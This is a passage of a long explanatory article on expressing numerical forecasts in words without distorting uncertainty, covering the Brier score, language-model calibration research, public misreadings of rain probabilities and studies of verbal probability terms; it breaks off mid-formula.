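# Turning numerical forecasts into prose without distorting the uncertainty

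## What a forecast contains and how a sentence can distort it

A probabilistic forecast assigns a numerical probability to a future event. Meteorologists, intelligence analysts, doctors and economists all issue such forecasts, and most people read or hear them as sentences in a weather bulletin, a briefing or a news story. Language models now write many of those sentences. Putting the number into words can distort the forecast, even when the forecast itself is good.

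A weather service gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. A group of analysts gives a 70% chance that a ceasefire will hold for six months, and adds that any figure from 55% to 80% would be plausible. Each forecast names an event and gives the likelihood, or probability, that it will happen. The analysts' range also indicates their confidence in the estimate, meaning how firmly the evidence supports the 70%.

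### The parts of a forecast

"Rain tomorrow" becomes a definite event only when someone specifies how much water counts, where, and between which hours. In an American forecast, the percentage normally refers to measurable rain at any one point in the area during the stated period. A 30% chance means that about 30% of days with conditions like tomorrow's bring such rain. Those days are the reference class, the set of cases from which the proportion is taken. A forecast that a ceasefire will last six months has no comparable set of near-identical cases, and the event needs a more detailed definition. The definition has to cover whether one mortar round ends the ceasefire, whether the six months run from the signature or from the last shot, and who decides.

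Reports of prediction-market prices can easily obscure which event was forecast. On Polymarket, traders buy contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so a contract's price serves as a probability. Petrov (2026), in *Iran Ceasefire Odds Fall to 69.5%*, reported one such price in November, for a contract on a 14-day pause in US strikes on Iran by 31 December. The article's summary gives those terms correctly, but someone who saw only the headline could conclude that a lasting truce had a 70% chance. A lasting truce is much harder to bring about than two weeks without American strikes.

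Even a carefully drafted forecast question can leave room for dispute. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a dispute that broke out in June after the United States and Iran announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. The contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities, and its terms, set out in 杨's *Polymarket伊朗和平合约陷争议* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, excluded temporary ceasefires. Traders who thought the condition had not been met pointed out that nobody had signed anything and that the strait would reopen for only 60 days. Others quoted Pakistan's prime minister, who had called the deal an immediate and permanent end to military operations. A reader who sees only a one-line summary is worse placed to judge what the forecast covers than these traders, who had money at stake and could read the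 contract.

Confidence in the estimate is easy to overlook, because a percentage already looks like a statement of uncertainty. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) imagine an analyst who puts a candidate's chance of winning at 50%. She may have studied the race rigorously and found it even, or she may never have looked into it and so have no reason to favour either candidate. The likelihood is 50% in both cases, but her confidence in it differs. Friedman and Zeckhauser break confidence down into the reliability of the available evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and responsiveness to new information, which is how far further study might move the number. The ceasefire will either hold or fail, so the forecast's 55% to 80% is a range for the estimate, not for the outcome. It is a range of reasonable opinion, because analysts could defend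 any figure in it on the evidence they have.

A likelihood can be high while confidence in it is low. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe a 2007 briefing in which Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, told President George W. Bush about a suspected nuclear reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. Hayden had no doubt that it belonged to a weapons programme, but analysts could not find the other facilities such a programme needs, so he gave the judgment with low confidence. By Hayden's account, Bush then decided against a strike because his policy of pre-emption required an imminent threat, which a low-confidence estimate could hardly establish. A briefing that gave only the likelihood would have omitted the low confidence behind that decision. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, similarly distinguish direct uncertainty,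 about a fact or number, from indirect uncertainty, about the quality of the knowledge behind it. Official guidelines for intelligence analysts also separate likelihood from confidence.

### Calibration and faithful wording

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a weather service is calibrated, rain falls on about 30% of the days when it forecasts a 30% chance. A single outcome cannot show whether a forecaster is calibrated. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) points out that when a general gives himself a 70% chance of winning a battle and loses, it is hard to know whether his judgment was flawed or he was unlucky. Testing calibration requires collecting all the battles given a 70% chance and checking whether about 70% of them were won.

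Friedman checked more than 60,000 estimates by 1,894 military and civilian officials, most of them from NATO members and partner countries. Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 58% of the time. These were quick survey answers, so they are better evidence about intuition than about finished intelligence reports, but the gap is very large.

A calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast does not help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), a benchmark for AI forecasters, therefore uses a standard decomposition that measures calibration separately from resolution, which is how well forecasts distinguish events that happen from events that do not.

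Faithful wording leads a reader to the probability the writer was given or holds, whether or not that probability is accurate. In meteorology, *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes consistency, the match between forecasters' judgments and the forecasts they issue, from quality, the match between forecasts and observations, and value, the benefit to people who act on the forecast. Faithful wording extends Murphy's consistency to the judgment the reader forms.

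A sentence can faithfully report a bad forecast. If one of Friedman's officials writes "I put this at 90%" and the reader believes 90%, the wording has conveyed the estimate accurately, but the reader is badly misinformed because statements of that kind were true little more than half the time. In the opposite case, a weather service with an excellent record gives a 30% chance of rain and a news writer turns it into "Rain is on the way tomorrow". An editor can fix the rain sentence by going back to the number, but fixing the official's sentence requires a better estimate.

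### A measure of distortion

The Brier score puts a figure on the damage. It is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a lower score is better. Let *p* be the true probability and *q* the probability that the reader ends up believing. With probability *p* the event happens and the reader scores (1 − *q*)². With probability 1 − *p* it does not happen and the reader scores *q*². The expected score is

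*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *q*² − 2*pq* + *p*.

Adding and subtracting *p*² turns this into

(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The term *p*(1 − *p*) does not depend on what the reader believes, so no wording can lower it. Even someone who believed exactly *p* would expect to score that much. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) proves the general point that even perfect probabilities have an expected score above zero if any of the events is uncertain. The term (*q* − *p*)² is the amount the distortion adds to the expected score. *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) gives the same expression as the penalty for forecasting *q* when the truth is *p*, and Nechepurenko and Shuvalov derive the whole identity to show that forecasters minimise their expected score only by reporting the true probability.

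Suppose the ceasefire does have a 70% chance of holding. A reader who believes 0.7 has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Another reader sees "The ceasefire will very probably hold" and settles on 0.9, which gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. The sentence has added 0.04, which is (0.9 − 0.7)², to an unavoidable 0.21. Mistaking a 30% chance of rain for an even chance also adds 0.04 to an unavoidable 0.21. The gap is squared, so small errors add little to the score. A reader who settles on 0.75 for the ceasefire adds only 0.0025.

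A single outcome can make the distorted sentence look better, so an editor who judged wording by whether each predicted event happened would learn to overstate. If the ceasefire holds, as it will seven times in ten, a reader who took the probability to be 0.9 scores 0.01 and one who took it to be 0.7 scores 0.09, where lower is better. In the other three cases, the reader at 0.9 does worse by a larger margin, with 0.81 against 0.49.

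Nobody can observe *p* for a ceasefire, so in practice one can compare the reader's belief with the number the writer started from. This tests faithfulness but not calibration. The forecast's error and the reader's error may also cancel. For example, a reader who takes an overconfident official's 90% for 60% has misread the sentence but ended up closer to the true probability. Writers cannot rely on this, because they seldom know in which direction a forecast is wrong. The score also does not account for stakes. It adds the same 0.04 whether a town overestimates or underestimates the chance of a flood by 20 points.

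### Five distortions

| Distortion | 30% chance of rain tomorrow | 70% chance that the ceasefire holds for six months, range 55% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong event | "It will rain for 30% of the day" | "There is a 70% chance of peace" |
| Wrong size | "It is as likely to rain as not" | "The ceasefire will very probably hold" |
| Wrong direction | "Rain is quite possible" | "It is not certain that the ceasefire will hold" |
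| Lost confidence in the estimate | "The chance of rain is 30%", when the forecaster knows the evidence is thin | "The chance is 70%", without the range |
| Doubt dropped altogether | "Tomorrow will be dry" | "The ceasefire will hold" |

Most errors of size come from verbal probabilities, which are words or phrases such as "likely" or "a small chance" that state how probable something is. The writer and reader may attach different numbers to the same word. Hedges, which are phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" that weaken a statement, can also cause errors of size by adding too much doubt. A few hedges around a 70% forecast may lead the reader to think the probability is 50%.

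Two phrases can describe the same probability but direct the reader's attention differently, a property called directionality. "There is a chance of rain" and "rain is unlikely" can both describe 30%, but the first draws attention to the rain and the second to its absence. A writer can get directionality wrong even when the wording fits the number, for example by giving a 70% chance of a ceasefire and then discussing only the reasons it might fail.

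A plain statement, one with no marker of certainty or doubt, could be classed as an extreme error of size. If "The ceasefire will hold" leads the reader to a probability of 1, the added penalty is 0.09. Plain statements have their own row in the table because they also give the reader no sign that a probability existed, and so no reason to ask for it.

The Brier measure does not capture every distortion. A bare "70%" leaves the reader at 0.7, so the measured loss is zero. But without the range, the reader cannot tell whether next week's talks might shift the estimate a long way, which could be a good reason to wait. The measured loss may also be zero when a reader has the right number but applies it to the wrong event.

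### How a language model is built

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers split an enormous body of writing into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust the model's numerical settings so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. To write, the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*). At this stage, the model's use of "likely" follows that of the people who wrote the text, and varies where they disagreed about its meaning.

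A model trained only to predict text may continue a question with more questions, so developers next train it on requests paired with the kind of answer they want. This stage is especially important for teaching the model to express doubt. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) observes that authoritative writing on the internet rarely contains any.

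Preference training follows, and it moves the model towards answers that people prefer. People compare two answers to the same request and choose one. They cannot judge everything the model might write, so developers use their choices to train a reward model, a second program that gives any answer a score *r*. Developers usually fit the scores so that the probability of a person choosing answer A over answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a wide gap means the higher-scoring answer is almost certain to be chosen. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of the answers that score well. Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the choices.

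People who compare two answers to a question about next year cannot check either against what happens, so they judge a confident 90% and a careful 70% by how the answers read. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before the later stages of training, but that those stages damage calibration even where accuracy improves. Separate experiments address whether reward models favour answers that sound sure.

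### The model's own doubt and a number it receives

When someone asks a language model when two countries signed an obscure treaty, the uncertainty is about the model's own answer. Researchers can estimate this uncertainty by repeating the question. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) sampled 20 more answers to each question and used the share that did not contradict the original as the model's confidence. They compared this with the answer's decisiveness, the probability a reader would assign to the answer from the text alone. Their faithfulness score is 1 minus the average absolute gap between decisiveness and confidence, so it uses the same comparison as (*q* − *p*)², without the squaring. The GPT and Gemini models of that time answered ordinary questions in plain statements even when their repeated answers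 conflicted. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) used a version of the score to evaluate models they had trained to hedge.

Faithfulness in this sense depends on the model's internal state, not on whether its answer is true. A model that gives the same wrong date twenty times and states it without hedging gets a perfect score. In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can fix.

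The analysts' 70% is different because a model given that number may write the same sentence in all twenty attempts. Repeated sampling would then show no doubt, but the sentence should still convey a 70% probability. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested this task in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*. They gave nine language models sets of simulated probabilities and asked them to choose one phrase for the event's likelihood and another for the prediction's uncertainty. The models did markedly worse on uncertainty, the experiment's closest equivalent to the ceasefire forecast's 55% to 80% range, and the errors persisted even when the researchers supplied the summary figures directly.

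When a model makes the forecast itself, its sentence should convey the probability it arrived at, say 70%. A separate question is whether it arrives at 70% each time. If asked twenty times, it might return figures from 50% to 85%. These figures all come from one system with one training history, so their spread is not a reliable guide to the range of reasonable opinion, and even a narrow spread would be weak evidence that other competent forecasters would agree.

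## How people read a chance of rain

Weather forecasters in the United States have given the public a percentage chance of rain since 1965, and researchers have asked people what they think it means for almost as long. Most people understand the size of the number well enough but disagree about which event it describes.

### What the forecaster means

The National Weather Service's *Precipitation Probability*, an explanation for the public, defines the chance of precipitation as the probability that at least 0.01 inch of water (about a quarter of a millimetre, usually enough to make puddles) will fall at a given point in the forecast area within the stated time. Snow is measured by its water content. If the forecast for a county is a 40% chance of rain this afternoon, any spot in the county has a 40% chance of getting at least that much between noon and 6 p.m. The percentage doesn't indicate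 how long or how hard it will rain.

Forecasters can arrive at the figure by multiplying two others:

probability of precipitation = *C* × *A*

*C* is the probability that rain will fall somewhere in the area, and *A* is the share of the area that will get measurable rain if any falls. Very different afternoons can produce the same 40%:

| Afternoon | Rain somewhere (*C*) | Share wet if it rains (*A*) | Chance at an average point | Chance that the whole area stays dry |
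|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showers that may not form | 80% | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Scattered showers that are sure to form | 100% | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| A broad band of rain that may miss the county | 40% | 100% | 40% | 60% |

Someone who plans to spend the afternoon in one garden can treat these afternoons alike, but someone who runs ten sports grounds across the county can expect the scattered showers to wet about four grounds and the broad band to wet all ten or none.

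Schaefer and Livingston (1988), in *What Does the "Probability of Precipitation" Mean?*, showed forecasters why the multiplication works. Suppose *N* rain gauges are spread over the area, and let *R*ᵢ be 1 if gauge *i* gets measurable rain and 0 if not. The chance of rain at that gauge, *p*ᵢ, is then the expected value of *R*ᵢ. The average chance over all the gauges is (1/*N*) Σ *p*ᵢ. The share of gauges that get wet is (1/*N*) Σ *R*ᵢ, and its expected value is also (1/*N*) Σ *p*ᵢ. The average chance of rain at a point therefore equals the expected share of the area that gets rain. That share is zero if no rain falls anywhere and averages *A* if some does, so its expected value is *C* × *A*.

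"Expected" here means averaged over many forecasts. If a service issues perfect 20% forecasts all season, rain will cover 20% of the area on average, though on a particular day it may cover all of it or none. The chance at "any given point" is also an average. If the chances at three gauges are 10%, 30% and 50%, the single forecast is 30%, which is three times too high for people who live beside the driest gauge.

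### How the formula misleads

The formula is correct but explains the forecast poorly. In 2008 the weather service's office in Peachtree City, Georgia, published it for the public in *Explaining "Probability of Precipitation"* and called *C* the forecaster's "confidence" that rain would fall somewhere in the area. *C* is the likelihood of that rain, not a measure of confidence in the estimate. The office also gave an example in which rain is certain and will fall on 40% of the area. From that example, a reader could easily conclude that a 40% chance of rain always means rain over 40% of the area, which the service rejects in its other explanation.

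Broadcasters have also made mistakes. In *What does a 30% chance of rain really mean?*, the Phoenix television station ABC15 asked whether a 30% chance of rain means a 70% chance of no rain, answered "Not exactly", and gave the formula as the reason. At any one spot, it does mean a 70% chance of no rain. The 70% is wrong only if readers take it as the chance that all of Phoenix stays dry, which could be zero on a day of scattered showers. The National Weather Service has since removed the formula from the Peachtree City page, which now gives only the probability of at least 0.01 inch at the forecast point.

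Professionals have also disagreed about which event the percentage refers to. Schaefer and Livingston quote a mathematician who asked a small sample of meteorologists and atmospheric scientists in 1968 and found no consensus. One distinguished weather researcher thought the percentage was the chance of rain somewhere in the area.

### Misreading the event and misreading the probability

By the late 1970s some American meteorologists wanted to take the percentages out of public forecasts, because studies had found that many people could not explain them. *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980) objected that those studies had tested only whether people knew what event the percentage referred to. Nobody had checked whether people understood the probability itself, or whether they understood forecasts in words any better. In May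 1979 the researchers gave a questionnaire to 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, most of them students who had answered an advertisement in a campus newspaper.

One question offered four meanings for a 30% forecast: rain for 30% of the period, a 30% chance of rain at any one point ("for example, at your house"), a 30% chance of rain somewhere in the area, or rain over 30% of the area if it rained at all. Only 39% of respondents chose the official meaning, the chance at any one point, while 56% chose the chance somewhere in the area. Respondents did much better on the questions about probability. For an 80% forecast, 90% picked the correct restatement. For a 20% forecast, 65% chose the correct answer, odds of 8 to 2 against rain. Most of the others chose rain on "exactly" two occasions in ten, which is wrong only because of the word "exactly".

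Murphy and colleagues then asked about the forecast "precipitation is likely today", and only 28% took it to refer to a particular point, compared with 39% for the percentage forecast. The difference could be chance in so small a sample, but the result does not support the idea that removing the number would remove the confusion. Of the 56 people who misread the worded forecast, 40 also misread the percentage. The exact split between "point" and "somewhere" is less certain. When the researchers gave an earlier version of the questionnaire to 236 people in other American towns, 51% chose a point and 43% an area.

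### The missing reference class

Hardly anyone in Eugene thought that 30% meant 30% of the time, but that reading was common in Europe. In the autumn of 2002, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues surveyed 750 people in public places in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens for *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005). They asked which statement best explained "There is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow". The choices were rain tomorrow in 30% of the region, rain tomorrow for 30% of the time, or rain on 30% of the days like tomorrow. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose days, which the researchers counted as correct. Only a fifth to a third did in the European cities, where time was the most common choice in each. Europeans also tended to pick days as the worst of the three explanations, and one person in Milan called a percentage of days "most absurd".

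People who read a 30% chance of rain as a share of the time or the region believe it will certainly rain and are unsure only when or where. A few people in New York and Berlin thought it meant that three in ten meteorologists expected rain. This "percent of forecasters" reading leaves it uncertain whether it will rain, but treats the forecast as a poll of meteorologists. If ten forecasters all put the chance of rain at 30%, they agree completely, and none of them thinks rain is more likely than not.

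Gigerenzer and colleagues argue that people misread "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" because it gives a probability for a single event without a reference class, so listeners supply their own. The researchers compare this with the case of a psychiatrist who used to tell patients that Prozac carried a 30% to 50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one, but many of his patients thought that something would go wrong in 30% to 50% of their own sexual encounters. He discovered this only after he started telling patients how many out of ten would have a problem, which seemed to worry them less.

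Official explanations sometimes added to the confusion. The Dutch meteorological institute said on its website that a higher percentage meant the meteorologist was more certain, but it set the percentages beside phrases about area, such as "in some places" and "in almost all the regions". In the United States, a National Weather Service glossary also lists terms for uncertainty and terms for coverage of the area against the same percentages. People also learned little from long exposure to the forecasts. Dutch media had given rain probabilities since 1975 and Greek mass media did not give them, yet only a minority in each country chose the days reading. Across the sample, people who had lived with such forecasts for more of their lives were only slightly more likely to choose it, with a correlation of 0.2.

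Murphy and colleagues attributed the confusion to the event being forecast, and Gigerenzer and colleagues attributed it to the reference class, the set of days the percentage refers to. A single sentence can omit both details. "It will rain on 30% of the days like tomorrow" doesn't say where the rain has to fall, so someone who took it to mean rain anywhere in the region would have answered correctly in the 2002 survey and incorrectly in the 1979 one. The correct option in the 1979 survey, in Eugene, specified a point but not a set of days.

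A survey of the American public by Morss, Demuth and Lazo (2008), *Communicating Uncertainty in Weather Forecasts*, comes close to testing the two kinds of knowledge in the same people. One question asked what a 60% chance of rain means. The correct answer was rain on "60% of the days like tomorrow", and the alternatives included rain in 60% of the region, rain for 60% of the time, and 60% of forecasters expecting rain. Another question described rain as likely, and the correct answer was that rain was likely at "any one particular point". One question was answered correctly by 29% of respondents and the other by 19%, but only 7% answered both correctly. Morss and her co-authors suspected that the phrasing of the options explained part of the difference, and later research supports this.

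### How far the surveys exaggerate

People can use a percentage properly without being able to define it. Peachey, Schultz and colleagues (2012), in *How Forecasts Expressing Uncertainty are Perceived by UK Students*, asked 92 Manchester students to explain "There is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow" in their own words. Two-thirds simply restated it, and 4% gave something like the days reading, that it rains on 60% of days like tomorrow. A restatement doesn't show whether the student found the forecast too obvious to explain or had no idea what the percentage referred to.

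Multiple-choice surveys have a version of the same problem. *Do location-specific forecasts pose a new challenge for communicating uncertainty?* (Abraham, Bartlett and colleagues, 2015) reports a 2013 survey of 274 members of the public in and around Reading, England. It used the question from the five-city survey, with "I don't know" and "other" added. Only 27% chose the days explanation, though it was still the most popular of the three. Many of those who chose "other" restated the forecast in ways that may have reflected some understanding. People under 40 and people with degrees were more likely to choose days. People who got their forecasts mainly from phones and websites did not do significantly better than those who relied on television, radio or newspapers.

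More recent work has also found low scores. Gómez, Molina and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptions, Uses, and Interpretations of Uncertainty in Current Weather Forecasts*, put a similar question to 71 Spanish students in 2019–20. About 20% chose the days reading and about 40% reworded the forecast. The students were taking courses related to meteorology or climatology but had little earlier training in either. Their forecast was for a 60% chance of 150 mm of rain in 12 hours, which is an extreme event, so the results are hard to compare directly with those for ordinary rain.

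Some of the failure comes from how the correct answer is worded. In *Not as gloomy as we thought* (Juanchich and Sirota, 2019), 92 Americans recruited online rated several explanations of a 30% forecast. They rated "It will rain in 30% of the days like tomorrow" the least correct and the hardest to understand and imagine, and about a third called it absolutely incomprehensible. Juanchich and Sirota then gave another 114 people a different correct option, which referred to 30% of an ensemble, a set of computer forecasts run from slightly different starting conditions. Among people who chose one of the listed explanations, 67% picked the ensemble, compared with 53% who had picked days in an earlier study of similar online workers. Because the groups came from separate studies, other differences between them may have contributed to the gap.

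In the same experiment, 73% chose the statement that rain was not certain to fall at all in their state, an encouraging sign that most people do not read a chance of rain as a certainty. But this question is also flawed, because under the weather service's definition, a 30% chance at a point can accompany certain rain somewhere in the state. The 17.5% who answered that it would definitely rain, with only the place uncertain, could have been describing a day of scattered showers. Juanchich and Sirota count that answer as wrong, and their account of how forecasters derive the percentage refers to rain "anywhere" in the forecast area.

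### Whether the misreadings do harm

People who cannot explain a 30% chance of rain may still plan sensibly with it, in which case surveys that ask them to define it would overstate the harm. This is probably true for some of the errors. Someone who thinks rain will cover 30% of the area, but does not know which part, should still give her own garden a 30% chance. Someone who thinks 30% is the chance of rain somewhere in the area will underestimate the risk at home. If she expects any showers to cover half the area, she will put her own chance at 15%, which adds only 0.0225 to her expected Brier score.

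The "percent of the time" reading can be much more harmful. If a farmer who needs a dry day for the harvest takes a 30% chance of rain to mean rain for 30% of the day, he believes that rain is certain. That belief adds (1 − 0.3)², or 0.49, to his expected score, and he may put off the harvest unnecessarily. The misreading matters less for a ten-minute walk, because he would still expect most of the day to be dry.

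Gigerenzer and colleagues asked at what probability of rain people would take an umbrella on an errand of about an hour. The average was 55.9% for those who chose the days reading, 53.5% for time and 50.6% for region. As one would expect, people who thought rain was certain somewhere or at some time were slightly more willing to take one, but the differences are small. Abraham and colleagues concluded that the people they surveyed generally made appropriate choices about rain despite their trouble with the definition. Peachey's students also took the stakes into account. Their most common threshold for moving a picnic indoors was a 60% chance of rain, but most would prepare to protect elderly people from dangerous heat at a probability between 10% and 50%.

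Experiments by Joslyn, Nadav-Greenberg and Nichols (2009) give some evidence on the other side. The researchers tested more than 450 college students in the Pacific Northwest in three experiments, according to the University of Washington. In one, students saw a forecast with a low or high chance of rain and answered how much of the time it would rain and over how much of the area. The correct answer to both questions was "can't tell from this forecast", and 43% gave it both times. This is a better test than asking for a definition, because a student could pass without knowing the phrase "days like tomorrow". Students who answered incorrectly were more likely to say they would carry an umbrella or wear a hooded jacket. The misreading may have made them cautious, although students who already expected rain might have answered incorrectly and planned for rain for that reason.

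All of these decisions were imagined, and most had low stakes. They support the objection for decisions about umbrellas and picnics, where a rough sense of "fairly unlikely" is usually enough, but they provide little evidence about the farmer, whose plans depend on whether it rains at all.

### Attempts to repair the forecast

Joslyn and her co-authors also tested adding the chance of no rain to the forecast. Some students saw only the chance of rain, while others saw both, as in "30% chance of rain, 70% chance of no rain". Across the experiment, 52% of students avoided both the time and area errors, and the odds of a mistake were significantly lower for those who saw both chances. The time and area readings both assume that rain is certain, and stating the chance of no rain counters that assumption. Pictures can encourage these misreadings. Peachey and colleagues note that when Joslyn's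 team filled a quarter of a pie chart with raindrops, some people took it to mean rain over a quarter of the area or for a quarter of the time.

Stating the chance of no rain doesn't make clear where that chance applies. Live Science's *Rainy Weather Forecasts Misunderstood by Many*, a news report on Joslyn's research, quoted her explanation of a 20% forecast and then said there was an 80% chance of no rain "anywhere in the forecast area". The 80% applies to a single point. If scattered showers are certain to wet a fifth of the area, the forecast is 20%, but there is no chance that the whole area will stay dry.

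Gigerenzer and colleagues proposed, but did not test, explaining that a 30% chance of rain does not refer to how long, where or how much it will rain, and that at least a trace of rain follows 3 out of 10 such forecasts. This would correct the time and area readings, but it does not tell people where the rain has to fall. Meteorologists also use "trace" for an amount too small to measure, which is below the official threshold. The explanation also changes the reference class from days with similar weather to 30% forecasts, and rain will follow three in ten of those only if the forecasters are calibrated.

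Juanchich and Sirota (2016), in *How to improve people's interpretation of probabilities of precipitation*, tested whether naming the reference class helps, in two studies with 1,337 people in Britain and the United States. It helped only when the forecast also specified the area. Replacing the percentage with a verbal probability did not help. This fits the results from Eugene, where people misread the event with or without a number. The findings suggest that explaining the percentage does little good until readers know what area the forecast covers.

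A writer who has the forecaster's definition can put most of it into one sentence: "There is a 30% chance of measurable rain at any given place in the county between noon and 6 p.m., and a 70% chance of none there." The ceasefire forecast also needs a definition, and a more precise percentage would not supply one. "A 70% chance that the ceasefire holds" could mean that no serious attack occurs anywhere for six months, that any given town has a 70% chance of staying quiet, or that the fighting stops for most of that time.

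## What probability words convey to readers

Replacing a percentage with a word makes the probability less precise, and the rain surveys found that it does not clarify which event the forecast describes. Psychologists have studied this loss of precision since the 1960s, mostly by asking people to put a number on each word. Average answers are similar across groups, but individual answers vary widely.

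### Translating words into numbers

*Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities* (Lichtenstein and Newman, 1967) reports the probabilities that 188 people assigned to 41 words and phrases. "Quite likely" averaged 0.79, but "quite unlikely" averaged 0.11 rather than the mirror-image 0.21. *How Probable Is Probable?* (Beyth-Marom, 1982) reports a study of political forecasters and groups 19 expressions into seven probability ranges.

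*Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) compared 20 such studies covering 52 expressions. The respondents were mainly students, doctors, other medical workers and science writers, and the averages for most expressions varied only modestly between studies. Mosteller and Youtz also proposed a rule for modified words. Adding "very" halves the distance to the nearer end of the scale, so if "likely" means 70%, "very likely" means 85%. Negation also halves the distance but moves the word to the opposite end, so "unlikely" means 15%. The rule fits the 1967 averages well. "Quite likely" averaged 79%, so the rule predicts 10.5% for "quite unlikely", which averaged 11%.

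Later data fit the rule less well. *Verbal probabilities*, by Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, reports a survey of 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian. On average, respondents took "likely" to mean 73% in sentences from American intelligence reports and 75% on its own. From those figures, the rule predicts about 13% for "unlikely", but the averages were 29% in the sentences and 22% alone.

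*The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) combined 21 studies from 1967 to 2018 and kept the 35 expressions that at least four of them had tested. The average probabilities people gave them were spread fairly evenly from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite", which Vogel and colleagues describe as a consensus across studies. But for 29 of the 35 expressions, the studies differed by more than chance would explain. Some had presented the words alone and others in medical, gambling or banking contexts, and only one had questioned patients. The 7% average for "impossible" can also mislead, because nobody can answer below zero and a few high answers can pull the figure up even if most people wrote 0% or 1%.

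### Why averages agree and readers do not

Similar averages can hide large disagreements. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, asked intelligence analysts to rate how well different probabilities fitted "likely". The best-fitting probability averaged 73% among 32 Canadians and 74% among 25 Britons, almost the same as among the public in Wintle's study. But the Canadians' answers had a standard deviation of 19 points. If those answers followed a bell curve, two analysts picked at random would differ by about 21 points on average. The average of 32 such answers has a standard error of only about 3 points because high and low answers cancel out, but the one person who has to act on the sentence can still read "likely" very differently from the average.

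The Brier score shows how much this matters. Suppose a writer turns the 70% ceasefire forecast into "likely" for readers like the Canadian analysts. Averaged over those readers, the added penalty (*q* − *p*)² is the squared error of the average reading plus the variance between readers:

(0.733 − 0.70)² + 0.187² = 0.001 + 0.035 = 0.036.

That is nearly as bad as every reader taking the 70% for 90%, which would add 0.04. Almost all of the penalty comes from disagreement among readers, so a word whose average interpretation was closer to 70% would barely reduce it. The British analysts agreed more closely, with a standard deviation of 10 points, so their penalty would be about 0.012.

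Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz (1989), in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, found that "likely" and "probable" were interchangeable, but individual readings of "likely" ran from 50% to 95%. Readings of negative words tend to vary more. Wintle and colleagues found a standard deviation of 21 points for "unlikely" and 13 for "likely", although some participants could see an official range for each word. One explanation they offer is that a positive phrase makes people think about the event itself, whereas a negative one leaves them to imagine its absence.

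The largest open dataset comes from an online quiz that more than 5,000 people chose to take. Kucharski reports in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that estimates for "realistic possibility" varied more than those for any other phrase tested. When people had to say whether "could happen" or "might happen" was more probable, they split almost evenly. More than half the numerical estimates were multiples of ten and almost a third ended in five, so a difference of two or three points between phrases means little.

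Some words may be safer than others. *Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk*, a systematic review, found five terms that laypeople and healthcare professionals interpreted reliably, judged by whether each term's numerical meaning was consistent across studies. That is a useful first filter, but individual readers can still disagree about a word that passes it, as the analysts' readings of "likely" show.

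### Membership functions

A word also covers a range of probabilities for each reader. *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms* (Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues, 1986) represents this range with a membership function, which scores how well the word fits each probability, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). A membership function is not a probability distribution. A membership of 0.5 for "likely" at 80% means that the reader finds the word a middling description of an 80% chance, not that she thinks there is an even chance that the speaker meant 80%.

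In *Direct and indirect scaling of membership functions of probability phrases*, Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox (1987) measured these functions without using numbers. Twenty graduate students looked at a computer drawing of a spinner divided into red and yellow and imagined a pointer spinning over it. In one task, they moved an arrow along a line to show how well a phrase described the chance of the pointer landing on yellow. In another, they saw two spinners and showed which one the phrase described better and by how much.

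Each student's answers were fairly stable across sessions, with an average correlation of 0.86, but the functions differed substantially between students. Of the 40 functions for "likely" and "probable" from the two tasks, 20 rose to a peak and then fell, while 17 kept rising up to 95%, the highest probability tested. Some people therefore think "likely" describes a near-certainty very well, while others think it needs a stronger word.

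A quicker method needs only three answers from each reader: the lowest probability the word could mean (*L*), the best estimate (*B*) and the highest (*U*). Ho and colleagues set membership to 0 at *L*, 1 at *B* and 0 at *U*, and joined the points with straight lines:

membership = (*p* − *L*)/(*B* − *L*) for *p* between *L* and *B*

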